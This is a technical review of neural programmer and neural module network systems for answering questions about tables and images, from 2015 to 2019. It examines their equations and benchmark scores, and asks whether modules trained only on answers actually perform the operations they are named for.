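All these parsers choose one program at a time and run it. The program either succeeds or fails, and a failure doesn't show which step to change. *Neural Programmer* (Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever, 2015) instead computes the results of all its operations and mixes them according to probabilities. This makes the choice gradual, so training can adjust every step of the program at once. The network was usually more than 99% accurate on artificial questions about artificial tables.

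Neelakantan, Le and colleagues (2016) then applied the design to WikiTableQuestions, in *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer*. This version has 15 operations, including `count`, `argmax`, `first`, `previous` and `print`. The programmers wrote them all, so the network doesn't have to learn what a maximum is. It runs for four steps and at each step chooses an operation and, where the operation needs one, a column. `reset` selects all the rows again and can also fill a step that a short program doesn't need. The probabilities of the operations are

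`α = softmax(U · tanh(W[q; h]))`

The vector q represents the question, and h represents the choices at earlier steps. W and U hold learned numbers, and U has one row for each operation. Softmax converts the operations' scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A similar formula gives probabilities for the columns.

Between steps the network keeps a number r for every row, which expresses how far that row is selected. The operations have to work with fractions as well as with 0 and 1. For row i, two of them compute

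`first: max(0, r[i] − sum of r over the rows above i)`

`argmax on gold: max(0, r[i] − sum of r over the rows with more golds than i)`

With all five rows of the medal table selected, r is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). `first` gives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), since every row but the top one has at least one row above it. `argmax` on the gold column gives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) too, since every nation but the Soviet Union has at least one nation with more golds. In the mixture, these two operations together give the Soviet Union's row a weight of

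`α(first) + α(argmax) · α(gold)`

A final `print` on the nation column turns the row weights into an answer. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, changes each number in the direction that makes the right answer more probable. Here it can do so by raising either term, but `first` has an advantage because it needs no column. If all five columns start out equally likely, α(gold) is only 0.2, so a small increase in α(first) adds five times as much weight to the right row as the same increase in α(argmax). Making the choice gradual helps the network find a program that works, but it does not resolve the ambiguity between the two programs.

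At test time the network drops the mixture and runs only the most probable operation and column at each step, so its answer is the exact result of a readable program. A single network answered 34.2% of the test questions correctly, and a combination of 15 networks reached 37.7%, slightly above the 37.1% of Pasupat and Liang's 2015 parser. A network that wrote out answers without using any built-in operations got 8.9% of development questions right. Neelakantan and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with one definite choice at each step, but the network failed to learn. They attribute this to there being millions of possible programs, very few of which earn a reward.

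They acknowledged that some programs that produced right answers were not correct in general. For "what team is listed previous to belgium?", the network selected the rows matching Belgium, moved up one row, and took the first row of the result. This gives the right answer only if Belgium appears once. They did not measure how common such programs were.

### What determined the choice of operations

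Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, examined which words led Neural Programmer to choose each operation. They used integrated gradients, a method that divides a change in a network's output among its inputs. It compares the real question with an empty one and moves from one to the other in small steps, adding up each word's influence along the way:

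`IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) dt`

F is the probability of choosing a certain operation, x is the question, x′ is the empty question, and t runs from 0 to 1 while the table stays the same. Suppose F is the product of two inputs that both go from 0 to 1, so that the operation becomes likely only when two particular words occur together. At point t, the slope with respect to each input is t, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 1/2. Each word therefore receives half the credit, and the credits add up to the full change in F, as they always do.

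The gold medal question is one of their examples. Neural Programmer answered it correctly using the operations `reset`, `previous`, `first` and `print`. On the five-row table above, `reset` selects all the rows and `previous` shifts the selection up by one, which drops Japan. `first` then picks the Soviet Union, and `print` returns its name. The program never compares medal counts. If the table were in alphabetical order, East Germany would come first and the program would return it instead.

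Given the same table and an empty question, the network chose `argmax` at the third step. With the actual question, it chose `first` instead. The attributions for this change add up to 0.99, so the probability of `first` rose from almost 0 to almost 1. The word "gold" contributed 0.98, and a signal that marks matches between the question and the column names contributed 1.96. The word "most", the only one that calls for a maximum, counted against `first`, contributing −0.62.

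To find out how often the network depended on such accidents, Mudrakarta and colleagues ran it on altered tables of the kind that Pasupat and Liang had generated. Accuracy fell by nearly a third, from 33.5% to 23%. This drop could understate the problem, because some programs that rely on row order will have passed if the altered tables keep sorted columns sorted. It could also overstate the problem, because Pasupat and Liang had found errors in the answers for altered tables, which may have caused some correct programs to fail.

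Other tests left the tables unchanged and changed the questions in ways that should not affect the answers. The attributions had shown that "not" tended to trigger `next`, `last` and `argmin`, and that "same" tended to trigger `next`. Mudrakarta and colleagues used such words to write phrases that added no meaning, and put them at the beginning or end of each question.

| Added phrase | Accuracy, phrase last | Accuracy, phrase first |
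|---|---|---|
| "in not a lot of words" | 10.0% | 20.6% |
| "in not many words" | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| "if its all the same" | 18.7% | 21.8% |
| "one way or another" | 20.0% | 23.5% |
| "do you know" | 29.5% | 31.2% |
| "please answer" | 30.7% | 32.3% |
| none | 33.5% | 33.5% |

The combined accuracy for the four harmful phrases was 3.3%. This is a worst case, since a question counts as correct only if the answer stays correct with every phrase in both positions. The most damaging single change reduced accuracy to 10.0%. The control phrases, "please answer" and "do you know", used words that had little influence according to the attributions, and their combined accuracy was 27.1%. The difference is good evidence that the attributions identified words that affected the choice of operations, although the harmful phrases are also longer and stranger than the controls.

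Removing words also caused errors. For "what ethnicity is at the top?", Neural Programmer used `next` because of the word "at", and without that word it gave a wrong answer. When Mudrakarta and colleagues removed such small words from the questions that the network had answered correctly, its overall accuracy fell to 28.5%. Yet it kept more than half of its accuracy with only "many", "number", "after", "total" and a marker for words that match the table, plus the information about matching columns. Having an explicit program had not kept the network from relying on so few words. Mudrakarta and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that answered questions about photographs without a program, which kept more than half of its accuracy when "color" was the only word left.

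Some of the network's choices did not depend on the question. When Mudrakarta and colleagues gave it a table and an empty question, it still produced a program, and on average 36.9% of the operations it chose for real questions matched those it chose for the empty one. Part of this overlap is harmless, because any question whose answer is an entry in the table has to end with `print`, as nearly all the programs for empty questions did. But the operations in the middle also depended on the type of table. Column names such as "rank", "gold" and "total" led to the program `reset`, `previous`, `argmax`, `print`. The `previous` step removes the last row, which in many medal tables holds the totals for all nations. The network bases this choice on the column names and not the entries, so it removes the last row even if that row is a nation.

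A readable program helps in such cases because anyone who knows what `first` does can see that it is the wrong operation for "the most gold medals", even though the answer is right. Given the same medal table and an empty question, the network produced a program that picked the nation with the highest number in the total column. Someone who had asked which nation won the most medals overall would have found nothing wrong with that program, because its operations are exact and it expresses the question. But the network would have run it whatever the question was, even an empty one.

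## The first neural module networks, 2015 to 2016

Neural Programmer's operations were exact because programmers wrote them for tables, which are already divided into rows and columns. For photographs, Andreas and colleagues kept a parser's tree-shaped analysis of the question but used learned modules for its steps, training them only on images, questions and answers.

### From the question to the layout

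The system built its layouts with existing tools and fixed rules. Andreas and colleagues first ran each question through the Stanford Parser, a program that works out the grammatical relations between words, such as which noun is the subject of a verb. It also reduces words to their dictionary form, so that "kites" becomes "kite". They then kept only the relations close to the question word and dropped small words such as articles. This left a short symbolic form:

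| Question | Symbolic form |
|---|---|
| What color is the truck? | `color(truck)` |
| What is standing in the field? | `what(stand)` |
| Is there a circle next to a square? | `is(circle, next-to(square))` |

A rule turned this form into a layout based on each word's place in the tree. Leaves, which have nothing below them, became `attend` modules. Inner nodes became `re-attend` modules if they had one argument and `combine` modules if they had two. The root became `measure` for yes/no questions and `classify` for all others. For example, `color(truck)` became `classify[color](attend[truck])`, where the word in square brackets identifies the version of the module. The published examples depart from the rule in two small ways. A "how many" question has `measure[count]` at the root, and when `is` has two arguments, a `combine[and]` merges them first.

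Andreas and colleagues read the first 50 parses in their training data for photographs. They judged that the parser had correctly analysed 80–90% of the questions about simple properties of objects, but it often got longer questions wrong. For example, it turned "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" into `be(people, likely)` instead of `is(people, work)`. Training could not correct such a layout, because the parser did not learn from the answers.

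### Five types of module

Most of the modules pass heatmaps to each other, with one number for every position in the image. The numbers do not have to add up to 1, so a heatmap can be empty, or can have a larger total when there are more objects.

| Module | Input | Output | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `attend[dog]` | image | heatmap | compares the image features at each position with a learned vector for "dog" |
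| `re-attend[above]` | heatmap | heatmap | a two-layer network that can move weight from any position to any other |
| `combine[and]` | two heatmaps | heatmap | merges them, ideally keeping what is active in both |
| `classify[color]` | image, heatmap | probabilities of answers | averages the image features, weighted by the heatmap, and predicts from the average |
| `measure[is]` | heatmap | probabilities of answers | predicts from the heatmap alone |

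The question "Is there a red shape above a circle?" uses four of the five:

`measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))`

Suppose the picture is a grid of nine positions, with a red square at the top centre, a blue circle in the middle and a red triangle at the bottom left. If every module does what its name says, the heatmaps are

```
attend[red]   attend[circle]   re-attend[above]   combine[and]
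  0 1 0           0 0 0             0 1 0             0 1 0
  0 0 0           0 1 0             0 0 0             0 0 0
  1 0 0           0 0 0             0 0 0             0 0 0
```

`re-attend[above]` receives the circle's heatmap and moves the weight up one position. `combine[and]` keeps the top centre, the only position active in both of its inputs, and `measure[is]` outputs yes because some weight is left. If the red square were below the circle, `re-attend[above]` would still mark the top centre but `attend[red]` would not, so the final heatmap would be empty and the answer would be no.

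Real heatmaps also contain values between 0 and 1. Andreas and colleagues showed the heatmaps their trained network produced when asked this question about one picture, and reported that each module did what the trace describes.

### Learning the functions as a by-product

Andreas and colleagues expected the modules to learn these functions through reuse in many layouts, "as a byproduct of the end-to-end training procedure". This training adjusts all the modules in a layout together to make the right answer more probable. In slides for a talk on the work, also called *Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues describe the specialisation of modules as "driven entirely by context". One of their examples is the module for "circle", which is used for both the question about a red shape above a circle and "What color is the shape right of a circle?"

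This argument is stronger for the 2015 design than for many later ones. `attend[circle]` receives the image and nothing from the rest of the question, so it produces the same heatmap for a given picture whatever else the question contains. If a module receives contextualised representations, its heatmap can vary with the rest of the question.

To test the idea, Andreas and colleagues created SHAPES, a set of 244 yes/no questions about simple arrangements of coloured shapes, with 15,616 images, an average of 64 per question. They compared their network with a baseline that received the image and the question but had no modules. The baseline used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common kind of recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word. The table gives accuracy in per cent by the number of modules each question requires.

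| | 4 modules | 5 modules | 6 modules | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 64.4 | 62.5 | 61.7 | 63.0 |
| Baseline with LSTM | 71.9 | 62.5 | 61.7 | 65.3 |
| Module network | 89.7 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 90.6 |
| Module network trained without 6-module questions | 97.7 | 91.1 | 89.7 | 90.8 |

On questions that required five or six modules, the baseline did no better than always giving the most common answer. The baseline was also fairly weak. A chart in the talk slides adds a network with attention but no named modules, which appears to reach 76.5%, closing almost half of the gap between the baseline and the module network.

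The last row is the best evidence that the modules learned functions that can be reused in new arrangements. A module that had learned a trick for one particular layout would probably have failed in a longer layout that it had never been part of, and these modules did not fail. However, accuracy cannot show whether each module learned the function it was named for.

For that, Andreas and colleagues relied on the printed heatmaps. They write that the colour detectors and attention transformations "behave as expected" and conclude that training "correctly allocates responsibilities among modules". This is a strong conclusion to draw from a single printed example. Among the errors they printed is one that counts against it. For "Is a red shape blue?" the layout was

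`measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], attend[blue]))`

and the network answered yes. If all four modules did what their names say, the red heatmap and the blue heatmap would never overlap, and the network would answer no for every picture. At least one module must have gone wrong on this one. The cause may have been poor eyesight and not a different function, for instance if the features of two neighbouring shapes ran together. Nobody can tell from the answer, and Andreas and colleagues did not count how often the heatmaps matched the shapes. Systematic comparisons of that kind came only in 2019 and 2020.

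### Photographs and the network that read the question

For photographs, Andreas and colleagues used VQA, a collection of more than 200,000 images, each with three questions written by people. The layouts became much simpler, with at most four modules and no `re-attend`, but the vocabulary was now so large that training involved 1,995 word-specific modules.

Here the system also had its side path, an LSTM that read only the question. The system combined the LSTM's prediction with that of the modules in a weighted geometric average, which in its simplest form is

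`p(y) ∝ p_modules(y)^w · p_LSTM(y)^(1−w)`

where y is an answer and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The symbol ∝ means that the system rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the picture shows a black bear and the question is what colour the bear is. The modules give black a probability of 0.7 and brown 0.3, while the LSTM gives black 0.1 and brown 0.9 because most bears in its training data were brown. With w = 0.5, the combined probabilities are about 0.34 for black and 0.66 for brown, so the system answers brown even though its modules favoured black. With w = 0.8, it answers black, by 0.56 to 0.44. The actual system adjusted the weighting for each case using features of the question and the image, and the layout and heatmaps do not show what weighting it used.

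Andreas and colleagues also tested the modules without the LSTM. The figures are percentage accuracies on test-dev, one of the collection's official test sets. The two rows without modules come from earlier work.

| | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, question only | 78.2 | 35.7 | 26.6 | 48.8 |
| Modules only | 69.4 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 42.7 |
| Modules and LSTM | 77.7 | 37.2 | 39.3 | 54.8 |
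| LSTM with image, no modules | 78.9 | 35.2 | 36.4 | 53.7 |

The modules alone did worse on every type of question than a network that was not given the picture. Andreas and colleagues attribute the weak yes/no results to overfitting, meaning that the modules fit the training examples too closely, and recommend redesigning `measure`.

On yes/no questions, the modules combined with an LSTM scored half a point lower than the earlier question-only LSTM. The modules may still have corrected some answers and made others wrong. But these scores are not evidence that a layout such as `measure[is](attend[clock])` accounts for the system's answer when it answers "yes".

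On "other" questions, however, which mostly ask for objects and attributes, the combination scored 12.7 points more than the question-only LSTM, so the modules must have contributed something from the image. It is less clear how much of this gain depended on attending to the right part of the image. If `attend[tie]` spread its weight evenly over the whole photograph, `classify[color]` would average the features of everything in it, and that average would still help to choose among the colours to which the LSTM gave a high probability. The network in the last row, which uses the image without any named steps, comes within 2.9 points of the combination on these questions.

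One of the printed errors shows that the layout may have little to do with the answer. For "Where does the tabby cat watch a horse eating hay?" the parser kept only "where" and "watch", which gave the layout `classify[where](attend[watch])`. The system answered "pen", but the correct answer was "barn". Andreas and colleagues list this among the answers that are plausible in advance but unrelated to the image. The modules never received the words "cat", "horse" or "hay", but the LSTM did, so it is the likelier source of "pen". Someone who took the layout as the explanation would instead conclude that the system had located the watching and classified the place.

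The 42.7% does not show that the modules did little in the combined system, because there they were trained together with the LSTM. Modules may learn something different when an LSTM handles grammar and common sense than when they work alone. Finding out what a particular answer depended on would require removing the LSTM from the trained system and checking whether the answer changed. Andreas and colleagues do not report such a test.

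They suggest a use for the modules that would have tested directly whether each one does what its name says. Someone searching a collection of photographs could write `IS(cat) AND NOT(IS(dog))` and assemble the trained modules by hand. The query has no sentence for an LSTM to read, so the search would work only if the "cat" and "dog" modules could find cats and dogs by themselves.

### Two versions of the 2015 network

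The scores for photographs given above, including the 42.7%, come from the preprint of November 2015. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016) had changed the system by the time they presented *Neural Module Networks* at the computer vision conference CVPR the following June. Feng's *Neural Module Networks*, a set of Princeton course slides on the published paper, lists the modules under new names, with `find` replacing `attend`, `transform` replacing `re-attend` and `describe` replacing `classify`. The features for photographs now came from a network that had been further trained to write captions.

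The published design also joins the LSTM to the modules at a different point, adding the LSTM's output, number by number, to the root module's output before further layers turn the sum into an answer. The successor paper of 2016 reports 58.6% on test-dev for the earlier module network, compared with 54.8% in the preprint, so the preprint's split between modules and LSTM does not apply to the published network.

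The change made the side path harder to see. In the preprint's design, the modules and the LSTM each predict an answer, so a reader could compare the two. In the published design, the root module no longer produces its own answer, because the model makes its prediction only after the sum.

### Choosing among layouts

A fixed rule produced only one layout per question, so the system could not correct a parser's error. In their 2016 paper on learning to compose networks, Andreas and colleagues had the system generate several layouts and learn which to use. They also extended the modules to databases, where each entry, such as a city or a state, is a list of features. A module spreads its attention over the entries as it would over positions in an image.

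For "What cities are in Georgia?" the layout is

`and(find[city], relate[in](lookup[Georgia]))`

`lookup[Georgia]` finds the entry for Georgia by matching the name and puts all its weight there. `relate[in]` should move that weight to the places in Georgia. If the database contains the cities Atlanta, Savannah and Miami, `find[city]` ideally gives each of them 1/3, and `relate[in]` gives 1/2 each to Atlanta and Savannah. `and` multiplies the two sets of weights, which leaves 1/6 each for Atlanta and Savannah and 0 for Miami.

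The main modules compute

```
find[i]         softmax(a ⊙ σ(B·v[i] + C·W + d))
relate[i](h)    softmax(a ⊙ σ(B·v[i] + C·W + D·w̄(h) + e))
and(h1, h2)     h1 ⊙ h2
exists(h)       softmax(max(h)·a + b)
describe[i](h)  softmax(A·σ(B·w̄(h) + v[i]))
```

W holds the features of all entries or image positions, v[i] is a learned vector for the word i, and h is the attention from the module below. w̄(h) is the average of the features, weighted by h. σ replaces negative numbers with 0, ⊙ multiplies element by element, and the remaining letters are learned parameters. `relate` works like `find` but adds a term, w̄(h), that describes what the module below attended to.

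The 2016 `and` module has nothing to learn because it is defined as multiplication, whereas the 2015 `combine[and]` had to learn intersection from answers. `lookup` is also fixed. The names of these two modules therefore describe them reliably, as the names of a parser's operations do. It remains uncertain whether `find`, `relate` and `describe` match their names, and a product of two wrong attentions is still wrong. Unlike `attend`, the new `find` cannot return an empty result, because softmax makes its weights add up to 1. In a database without cities, it can only spread its weight thinly over other things.

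To generate candidates, the system collects the nouns, verbs and prepositional phrases attached to the question word or to a form of "to be". An ordinary noun or verb becomes a `find`, a name becomes a `lookup`, and a prepositional phrase becomes a `relate` on top of the module for its noun. The system then takes every subset of these fragments, joins its members with `and`, and puts either `exists` or `describe` at the top. "Cities" and "in Georgia" make three non-empty subsets and hence six candidates. A small network scores each candidate z from a vector f(z), which lists the modules it contains, and from h(x), an LSTM's reading of the question x:

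`s(z | x) = a · σ(B·h(x) + C·f(z) + d)`

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Scoring is cheap, but running a layout on an image is expensive, so during training the system draws one layout at random according to these probabilities and runs only that one. It adjusts the modules in the usual way. For the choice of layout it uses policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning, which changes the scoring network in the direction

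`∇ log p(z | x) · log p(y | z, w)`

The first factor is the direction that makes the drawn layout more probable. The second is the reward, the logarithm of the probability that the layout gave to the correct answer y in the image or database w. Suppose two layouts are equally likely, and the first gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. Their rewards, −0.22 and −1.61, are both negative, so each layout becomes less probable whenever the system draws it, but the second loses about seven times as much probability per draw. Over many draws, probability shifts to the first layout.

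Like all training on answers, this reward can favor a wrong layout that happens to give the right answer. Some candidates leave out part of the question, and `find[city]` alone does just as well as the full layout if every city in the database is in Georgia. The modules also learn from whichever layouts the system samples, so they can adapt to a poor layout, which then earns a higher reward the next time. The system could choose only among fairly flat layouts, with at most one `and`. Ronghang Hu and colleagues removed this limit in *Learning to Reason* (2017) by having a network generate layouts from scratch.

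Andreas and colleagues tested the database version on GeoQA, a set of 263 questions about United States geography. It answered 54.3% correctly, against 51.7% for a module network with fixed layouts and 48% for a conventional semantic parser. The lead over fixed layouts was only about seven questions. That lead was wider, at 42.9% against 35.7%, on a version of GeoQA that distinguishes "What cities are in Texas?" from "Are there any cities in Texas?" Choosing the layout ought to help there, since the two questions need different modules at the top.

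Choosing layouts raised accuracy on questions about photographs only slightly, from 58.7% to 59.4% on the final test set. Andreas and colleagues found that simple candidate layouts worked best for these questions, so they used only `find`, `and` and `describe`. They also kept the side path, which computes a score for each answer from the question and adds it to the modules' score. This, they write, "allows the question to influence the answer directly". They describe this addition only for photographs.

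They again printed a few attention maps, in which the system attended to a sheep's ear and a woman's clothing when the questions were about those things. They noticed that it tended to attend to a broad window around the object, and considered this an advantage because a question such as "Where is the cat?" requires knowledge of the surroundings. `describe[where]` receives only an average of what `find[cat]` has marked. If `find[cat]` marked only the cat, the average would contain little information about the sofa under it. Training on answers therefore rewards `find[cat]` for marking part of the sofa too.

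## Learned layouts and high scores on synthetic images, 2017 to 2019

The questions in VQA came without correct programs, so Andreas and colleagues had no record of the steps their layouts should have contained. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) provided such a record by generating both the pictures and the questions by computer. By 2019, the scores of systems that ran explicit programs had risen from 72% to almost 100% on these questions. Their designs ranged from modules that differed only in name to modules that were ordinary code.

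### Questions with known steps

CLEVR consists of 100,000 rendered images, each showing three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. Because software placed the objects, there is a complete list of what each image contains. Software also wrote the questions, nearly a million of them, from 90 program templates with about four wordings each. For "How many red things are there?" the program is

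`count(filter_color(red, scene()))`

`scene` returns all the objects in the image, `filter_color` keeps the red ones, and `count` counts them. Running the program on the list of objects gives the correct answer and the correct result of every step.

The generator rejected questions with needless detail, such as one about "the cube to the right of the sphere" when the image has only one cube. Even so, a system can often get the answer without carrying out every step. One image shows a grey cylinder with a large brown cube behind it and a small brown cube in front. The question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" has the program

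`query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, relate(behind, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, scene()))))))`

where `unique` checks that exactly one object is left. Suppose a neural `relate[behind]` simply passed on every object. The next step would keep both cubes, and the answer would still be brown. Johnson and colleagues call the shortest version of a question that has the same answer on the same image its effective question, which here is "What color is the cube?" For the systems they tested, accuracy on questions about attributes fell as the effective question grew longer but did not depend on the length of the full program. A right answer is therefore evidence only about the steps that the image made necessary.

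### Identical modules with different names

Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, built as little as possible into their modules. A recurrent network converts the question into a program, which is a sequence of function names, and the system assembles one module per function. All modules with one input share the same design, a small block of two convolutional layers, which compute new features for each position from the features around it. `filter_color[red]` and `count` therefore start out interchangeable, and they come to differ only because they occupy different places in the training programs.

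The modules pass each other 128 numbers for each of 14 × 14 positions, or 25,088 in all, where a heatmap would have 196. Each block also adds its input to its output, so a module can easily pass on everything it received. `filter_color[red]` could therefore mark the red objects without removing the others, and `count` could ignore the unmarked ones and give the same answers.

Training the program generator and the modules from answers alone is hard. The generator has to find the right program with no information about what the functions do, and the modules have to learn from programs that may not fit the question. Johnson and colleagues therefore trained the generator on some annotated programs first, then the modules on the programs it produced, and finally both together by reinforcement learning. Accuracy was 96.9% with all 700,000 annotated programs, 95.4% with 18,000 and 88.6% with 9,000.

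Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, found that after training on just 9,000 annotated programs, this system recovered only about half of the correct programs and tended to produce long wrong ones that led to the right answer. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since two different programs can mean the same thing.

Johnson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that "the individual modules do in fact perform their intended functions". They computed pictures of how strongly each position in the last feature map affected the answer scores, and these highlighted the right objects. When they swapped one module for another, such as left for right or purple for blue, both the picture and the answer changed. This is weak evidence, because any network that answers two different questions correctly will respond to the difference between them, however the work is divided among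 its modules. The pictures are also unreliable for steps in the middle of a program. In *Transparency by Design*, Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018) made such a picture for an intermediate step, then replaced a later module for identifying colour with one for identifying size. The picture changed, even though replacing a later module cannot affect the output of an earlier step.

### Modules that pass attention maps

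*Learning to Reason* kept the specialised modules of the earlier networks, and its modules pass each other only heatmaps. Three of them follow fixed rules at least in part. `and` takes the smaller of two values at each position, `or` takes the larger, and `filter` applies `and` to the heatmap it receives and the output of a `find`. A `filter` can therefore lower the values it receives but never raise them. `find` itself is learned:

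`find = conv2(conv1(image) ⊙ W·t)`, with `t = Σ α(i)·w(i)`

Here conv1 and conv2 are convolutional layers, W holds learned numbers, and t is an average of the word vectors w(i), weighted by α(i). The network learns these weights, which determine which words the module receives. The 2015 design had separate parameters for `attend[circle]` and `attend[red]`, whereas this one has a single `find` for all words.

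This freedom lets a module do work intended for a later one. In one printed example, a `find` that should locate a "metallic red thing" also drew on the word "right", which belonged to the following `relocate` step. The paper suggests that this lets the network concentrate on the left half of the image, since the next step will look to the right of whatever `find` locates. That may help accuracy, but a `find` that neglects half the image does not reliably locate metallic red things.

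The model used a recurrent network to write each layout one module at a time. In the first stage of training, it imitated expert layouts, which hand-written rules had produced from CLEVR's programs. In the second stage, it tried its own layouts and adjusted their probabilities by policy gradient, comparing each layout's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer was, with a running average of recent losses. If the average was 0.5, a layout with a loss of 0.2 became more probable and one with a loss of 0.9 less probable.

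Imitation alone gave an accuracy of 78.9%, and the second stage raised it to 83.7%. On questions that compare attributes, most of the improvement came from comparing two objects' colours, where accuracy rose from 52.5%, barely above chance, to 82.8%. In one example from the paper, the second stage inserted an extra `filter` before `compare` to clear attention from empty areas. The expert layout already expressed the question without this step, so the extra `filter` made up for an imprecise module. Without expert layouts, the system reached only 69.0%.

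In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) reduced this dependence on expert layouts. Like Neural Programmer, their network runs every module at every step and takes a weighted average of the results, so gradient descent can train the whole system.

The modules exchange heatmaps through a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first one removed. To compare a cube with a sphere, one `Find` puts the cube's heatmap on the stack, a second `Find` puts the sphere's on top, and `Compare` takes both off. If the learned weights at some step are 0.9 for `Find` and 0.1 for `NoOp`, which does nothing, the new stack is 90% the result of `Find` and 10% the old stack.

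Accuracy was 96.5% with expert layouts and 93.0% without. After training, one module received nearly all the weight at each step, over 98% on average even without expert layouts. When Hu and colleagues forced the model to use only one module at each step, accuracy fell by less than four points. The single module that a reader sees at each step is therefore a good approximation to the layout, though a few answers depended on the other modules.

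*Learning to Reason* averaged separate word vectors for its text inputs, whereas this network averages the outputs of a recurrent network that has read the whole question. These contextualised outputs can carry information meant for other steps into `Find`.

Mascharka and colleagues removed that route. Their modules have no text input, and each performs one fixed operation, such as attending to red objects. The modules that locate objects pass on only an attention mask, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each position. An `Attention` module multiplies the image features by the mask it receives, which removes the features at positions with a value of 0, and computes a new mask from the result. `And` and `Or` are fixed rules that again take the smaller and the larger of two values, respectively. `Relate` has layers that cover the entire image, because an object at one edge can be to the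 right of an object at the other.

Mascharka and colleagues point out that a network can learn to ignore attention when its use is optional, whereas their modules have to use the attention mask. But the mask doesn't fully determine how the network produces an answer. The `Query` modules, which also do the counting, receive the image features with the mask and pass a full set of features to a final classifier, so they don't have to count by adding up the objects in the mask. Mascharka and colleagues trained the modules on CLEVR's correct programs. For testing, they reused the program generator from the 2017 system that had identical modules, and reached 99.1% accuracy.

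### Fixed operations on recognised objects

Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, wrote all the operations as code and left the network to learn the concepts they use. A detector first finds the objects in the image. For each object o, the system estimates the probability that it is, for example, a cube:

`P(cube) = σ((⟨ShapeOf(o), v(cube)⟩ − γ) / τ)`

`ShapeOf` is a learned function that turns the object's features into a vector representing its shape, and v(cube) is a learned vector for the concept. The angle brackets stand for the similarity between the two vectors. σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and γ and τ are constants that shift and scale the similarity. With γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, for instance, a similarity of 0.5 gives a probability of about 0.95, and a similarity of 0.1 gives about 0.27.

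The set of objects at each step is a list of such probabilities, one per object. `Filter(Cube)` uses a fixed rule to combine the list it receives with each object's probability of being a cube. If it returns the wrong objects, either its input or the learned concept is wrong, and anyone can check the concept on a single object. Mao and colleagues reported that the concepts classified about 99% of object properties correctly. Results for spatial relations were lower because CLEVR has no direct questions about them.

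The system recovered over 99.9% of the programs without training on annotated ones. A parser rewarded only for right answers might have settled on spurious programs, as the parsers for tables did. The order of training, which Mao and colleagues found essential, seems to have prevented this. The system first saw scenes with at most three objects and short questions such as "What's the color of the cylinder?", which leave few ways to be right by accident. Questions about relations came next, followed by longer questions. Final accuracy was 98.9%. The detector, however, required annotated boxes around the objects in 4,000 images. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) still presents this learner as its framework for understanding scenes.

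Yi and colleagues fixed even more of the system in advance. Their network turns the image into a table that lists each object's shape, size, colour, material and position, and a program written in Python answers the question from the table. This is again a semantic parser with a database, except that a vision network fills in the database, so an error must come from the table or the program. If the program doesn't make sense, for example because one step returns a number where the next expects objects, the system picks an answer at random, so even here the printed program does not always explain the answer.

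The vision network was trained on 4,000 images with labelled objects. The question parser started with 270 annotated programs, three for each of CLEVR's 90 templates, and then learned from answers. The system reached 99.8% accuracy, compared with 74.4% when the parser started with only one program per template.

### The scores, and two networks without programs

The table gives overall accuracy on CLEVR in per cent, from the test set for some systems and the validation set for others. Systems that learn every operation come first. The last three rows are for comparison.

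| System | Operations written as code | Program supervision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues, identical modules | none | 700,000 programs | 96.9 |
| | | 18,000 programs | 95.4 |
| | | 9,000 programs | 88.6 |
| *Learning to Reason* | `and`, `or`, part of `filter` | expert layouts | 83.7 |
| | | none | 69.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, soft layouts | `And`, `Or`, part of `Filter` | expert layouts | 96.5 |
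| | | none | 93.0 |
| Mascharka and colleagues | `And`, `Or` | 700,000 programs | 99.1 |
| Mao and colleagues | all, on learned concepts | none | 98.9 |
| Yi and colleagues | all, on a table of objects | 270 programs | 99.8 |
| FiLM | no program | none | 97.6 |
| MAC | no program | none | 98.9 |
| People | | | 92.6 |

Two of the later papers give 88.8% for *Learning to Reason*. That is probably a copying error, because 88.8 is also the average of its four scores for comparing attributes.

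FiLM and MAC answer the same questions without writing or running a program. In FiLM, which Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, introduced, one image network handles every question. The question affects it only by rescaling and shifting its features:

`new feature = γ · feature + β`

The network computes γ and β from the question, with a separate pair for each type of feature. It has no `filter` or `count` modules, yet it scored higher than the 2017 system that used identically structured modules and was trained on 700,000 programs.

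*Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) introduced MAC, a chain of identical cells, 12 by default. Each cell has a control part, which attends to words in the question, and a memory part, which collects information from the image. No cell is assigned a particular operation in advance.

FiLM and MAC do about as well on CLEVR as module networks, though they have no modules with assigned jobs. A network that answers nearly all of CLEVR's many-step questions therefore doesn't necessarily have modules that each do their own job. The modules in other systems may still do what their names suggest, but a network can reach this accuracy without the intended division of labour. Identical modules that pass 25,088 numbers to each other have ample capacity to do the same.

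The argument is stronger when the operations are code. In Yi and colleagues' system, `count` is certain to count, so the 99.8% accuracy is informative about perception and translation. It is good evidence that the table of objects is nearly always right where the questions depend on it.

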